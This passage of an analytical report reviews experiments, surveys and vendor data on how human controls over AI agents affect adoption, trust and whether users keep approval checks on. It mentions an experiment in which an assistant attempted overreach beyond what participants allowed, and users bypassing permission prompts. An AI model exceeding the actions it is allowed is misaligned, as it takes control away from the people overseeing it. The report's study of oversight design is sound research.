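The best causal evidence on what gets people to start using a system comes from forecasting experiments that predate today's AI agents. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had found earlier that people who see a formula make mistakes often go back to human judgement, even when the formula is more accurate. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), they looked for a solution. In the first study, 288 people predicted how 20 high-school students had done on a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. They could get help from a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all. In another group, people who chose the model could adjust every forecast by up to 10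 percentiles, and in a third they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

People chose a forecasting model considerably more often when they could change its forecasts, and they predicted better as a result. How much they could change the forecasts made little difference. In a later study, people who could change the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose a model the next time.

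Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bike rentals. When people could not change the model's predictions, 51.1% chose to use it. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% did. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the option to adjust probably caused the increase. Charts showing how the model worked had no clear effect, as 63.9% of people who saw them chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not.

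The average error also fell, from 128 bikes to 110. Most departures from the model made predictions worse, so the gain probably came from more people using the model. The retailer might see a similar effect if it lets staff edit the assistant's draft replies. The edits may not improve the replies much, but staff who can make them may be more willing to try the assistant.

The size of the effect depends on the alternative. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an experiment in which 292 people chose between recommendations from a model and from another person, described as equally accurate. People chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its answer, and the option to adjust the answer raised this by 7 percentage points. The increase was much larger in the bike experiment, where the alternative was the participant's own judgement.

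These experiments are an imperfect guide to AI agents. Changing a forecast takes seconds and the person can pick any number within the limit, while an approval prompt usually offers only yes or no. The forecasts also had no side effects, so a control that makes someone comfortable with a prediction about bikes may not reassure them about an agent with access to their email.

### What people say they would delegate

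Surveys about agents find a similar wish for control. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey of 289 people in the United States. In their written answers, they favoured letting AI do a substantial part of a task while a person kept oversight, approval or the final decision. People who trusted AI more, had already used it for the task or expected to save money wanted more automation, while those who worried about losing personal fulfilment wanted less. Respondents also distinguished between who should lead the work and who should make the final decision, so asking only how much the AI should do would miss some of their preferences.

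In a survey of software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant an agent permission in an isolated environment, and 55.1% said the same when safeguards constrained risky actions. However, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

What people say in advance can differ from what they do. Before Yan's experiment, participants said whether an assistant should take various actions. The group with standing rules later received 56 approval prompts for overreach of a kind they had said should "never" happen, and approved 24 of them. Yan's data can't show whether they had changed their minds for a good reason.

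Students in one study delegated to an AI assistant less cautiously than the surveys suggest. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) had 73 students complete 16 tasks on a website for managing posts and users. One group could choose between working by hand and asking the assistant, and another was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. The researchers found no significant link between the type of operation and how much students used the assistant, so there was no sign that students kept deletions for themselves. By contrast, 69.2% of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they were less likely to let an agent delete files.

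The students had little to lose, because the posts and users belonged to an experiment. Their use of the assistant also varied widely, with differences between individuals accounting for about half of the variation. If the retailer finds that staff delegate 50% of their cases, that could mean everyone delegates half, or half the staff delegate everything and the others nothing. Changing the approval thresholds would do little for those who delegate nothing if they don't want an assistant.

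The assistant reduced clicking and scrolling, but it didn't make the students significantly faster. An employee who tries the retailer's assistant and saves no time has a reason to stop using it, even if its permissions are very good.

### What companies report

The person who decides whether a company adopts an agent is often not the person who will use it. A security or legal team may have to approve a tool that support staff or programmers already want.

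Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, hated approving every command, but that turning the checks off was too dangerous for security and legal reasons. One engineer began building an automated reviewer that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person, but dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode.

Auto mode plausibly made a new kind of use acceptable at Nuro, where agents can now run experiments overnight, which would be impossible if someone had to answer prompts. But Nuro had adopted Claude Code before auto mode existed, so auto mode didn't persuade it to start. Garner Health had also given Claude Code to all 550 employees while its engineers were still maintaining lists of approved commands by hand. In both companies, auto mode seems to have changed how people used an agent they already had. Anthropic's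 selection of customers also leaves out companies that tried auto mode and disliked it.

A broader survey suggests that many companies don't wait for good controls before giving AI more authority. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports responses from 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 70% said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year ago, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. If everyone answered both questions, at least 21% (70% minus 49%) reported the first but not the second.

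The 70% covers companies that have removed approval from some decisions, so their agents may still need approval for others. A company that lets an agent sort support tickets without approval could count the same as one that lets it change live systems. Removing approval may also be sensible when a rule in code works better.

In the same survey, 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. This is evidence against the claim that companies won't adopt AI without controls. Better controls might still have persuaded more cautious companies to start, or let the others use agents for more tasks. Testing this would require asking companies that delayed or cancelled a rollout why they did so. Fear of exposing documents is a likely reason, given the problems with old file permissions, but the figures above don't measure it.

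Zorz also quotes Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells software for restricting connections between systems. Nandakumara blames friction for the weak controls, arguing that "no one wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful". He says companies plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, but rarely do. Illumio benefits if companies worry about this, but his explanation fits another survey result. Most respondents agreed that limiting AI's access mattered more than trying to predict every threat, yet only a quarter named explicit limits on what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, fewer than chose any other option.

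### Whether people keep the checks switched on

Data on continued use come mostly from programmers, and mostly from Anthropic. Software development accounts for nearly half of the agent activity on Anthropic's public programming interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Customer service accounts for no more than a few percent, so these figures may have little bearing on the retailer's staff.

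Many people avoid repeated prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a typed command. This figure includes people who did either only once, and it combines two very different choices. Clicking "don't ask again" for one harmless command creates a narrow standing rule, while bypass mode removes nearly all the prompts.

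Anthropic also reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. This is a share of sessions, so heavy users count more. If 10% of users always worked in bypass mode and each ran three times as many sessions as any other user, they alone would produce the 25%. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

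Bypassing the checks can be reasonable when the agent runs in a sandbox, where it can't reach anything important. Anthropic describes sandboxing as a safe way to avoid constant prompts, but says it takes work to maintain because every new capability needs configuring. The bypass figures don't show how many of the sessions ran in a sandbox.

The figures also cover only people who still use the product. They leave out programmers who quit because they found the prompts unbearable or because the agent seemed too dangerous. The figures are good evidence that users work around friction, but they can't show whether friction reduces the number of users.

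### Reading the 25% figure

Anthropic also reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, auto mode users "ship about 25% more PRs". A PR, or pull request, is a set of code changes submitted for others to review and merge. Anthropic doesn't say whether "ship" means submitting PRs or merging them, what period the figure covers, or how it made the comparison.

The figure measures output, not adoption. It would rise if programmers split the same work into smaller pieces, and it doesn't measure code quality.

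Self-selection is a bigger problem. The people who turn on a feature for long, unattended tasks are probably those who already use the agent heavily. Suppose a company has 50 programmers who submit 10 changes a week and 50 who submit 6, and auto mode has no effect on anyone's output. If 36 of the busier programmers and 14 of the others turn it on, auto mode users will average 8.9 changes a week and everyone else 7.1, a 25% gap that comes entirely from who chose to use it.

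The true effect could still be positive. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default, and a programmer who doesn't have to answer prompts can do something else. But a product that stops asking for approval will almost certainly interrupt less often, and the 25% figure doesn't show whether the extra time produces more useful work.

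### How autonomy changes with experience

In early 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use its agents. New Claude Code users let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was above 40%, The Decoder reports. Claude Code's longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, although the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds.

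Anthropic attributes the rise in the longest stretches to a gradual build-up of trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product. The rise was steady, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump with each new release.

The difference between new and experienced users has other possible explanations. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group even if nobody's attitude changed. Claude Code also required manual approval for each action by default at the time, so nearly everyone started that way. Anthropic acknowledges, in text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that users may partly have been adjusting the product to preferences they already had.

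Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets the rise as a shift from approving each action, which leaves less reason to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that experienced users interrupt at the right moments. In 32% of interruptions, the user added missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user might stop the agent whenever it is slow but never notice when it deletes the wrong file. To measure warranted trust, Anthropic would also need to know which actions were wrong and how many users caught.

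### Feeling in control

Stated trust is still useful to know, because people act on it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tested delegation on grammar, travel and image questions, and found that people who believed more strongly that the AI would be right were much more likely to hand it the decision. The link was weakest for image questions, where people already delegated a lot. AI literacy made no reliable difference.

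A product can raise people's confidence without making them safer. Yan asked participants to rate five statements, including whether they felt in control and whether they would use the interface for a real assistant. The ratings for standing rules didn't differ reliably from those for either alternative, although people with standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action. With only 34 to 44 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in the ratings. Even so, if the retailer had relied on a satisfaction survey to choose between these designs, it would not have known that one of them let through much more overreach.

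Participants also answered these questions before seeing a final list of everything the assistant had done. They had received a message after each action, but the complete list might have changed how some of them felt. The retailer could show staff a weekly list of refunds that turned out to be wrong, then ask how much they trust the assistant.

In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people who could adjust a recommendation rated their confidence at 48 out of 100 on average, compared with 41 for those who couldn't, but their adjustments reduced accuracy. They were less likely to correct recommendations with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did correct large errors, they tended to make smaller changes.

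The participants received no feedback on their accuracy, so they had no chance to learn. Dietvorst and colleagues found that, after feedback, people did better in the long run when the experiment limited how far they could adjust the model. This suggests that the retailer should give staff some discretion over the assistant's proposals, within limits set in code, and tell them afterwards which decisions were right.

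Companies can be overconfident in the same way as individuals. In the survey that Zorz reports, 84% of decision-makers claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% could audit every action, so at least 35% claimed visibility without being able to check everything an agent had done. Some of them may have meant that they had a reasonable overview, but an overview is little help for finding and reversing a single bad refund.

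Showing people better evidence when they decide whether to approve an action can improve warranted trust. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved legitimate actions more often than unsafe ones, by about 37 percentage points with a short description and 62 with linked evidence. But the prompt with linked evidence took twice as long to read, and the experiment didn't measure whether people would tolerate it every day or try to switch it off.

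### Does control help adoption or get in the way?

Having to approve every action takes more effort than having the option to intervene. In the forecasting experiments, people who were happy with the model's answer could leave it alone, but a programmer who has to approve every command is interrupted even when nothing is wrong. This probably explains why people who prefer systems they can adjust may still click "don't ask again".

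People accept some required checks. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, most participants preferred intermediate checks to a single check at the end. People may like a control that saves them more work than it creates.

Evidence from real use supports the claim that repeated approval prompts push people to switch checks off more strongly than the claim that controls increase adoption. Gusto, for example, adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. The claim about adoption has better causal evidence, but that evidence comes from studies of forecasting. For agents, the claim rests mainly on surveys and a few companies' accounts. It is most convincing when the control satisfies someone who could otherwise forbid the product, such as Nuro's legal team, and least convincing when the control adds prompts for the people doing the work.

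Many of the retailer's limits shouldn't slow staff down in ordinary use. For example, staff won't notice that the refund tool can pay only the original card unless they try to pay another one. Limits like this can reassure a security team without giving support staff a reason to avoid the assistant.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies gave similar people the same agent for their real work, randomly varied its controls and followed the users for months. Such an experiment could compare approval of every action, automated review, and fixed limits with few approval prompts. It would need to record who started using the agent, who kept using it, who switched the controls off, what people said about the agent and how well they told its good actions from its bad ones.

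It would also need many participants. Suppose 60% of people still use an agent after three months and a better design would raise that to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.3)}{(0.7 - 0.6)^2} \approx 350$$

people. That is too many for the retailer's support team but easy for a large vendor.

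Anthropic may already have data for a rougher comparison. On 14 August 2026, it began making auto mode the default for new sessions on Team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to choose it. Comparing how use changed on the two plans before and after that date would reduce self-selection, because Team users didn't choose when the default changed. The comparison would be imperfect, since Enterprise customers differ from Team customers in other ways and some had already turned auto mode on, but it would still be more informative than comparing people who chose auto mode with people who didn't.
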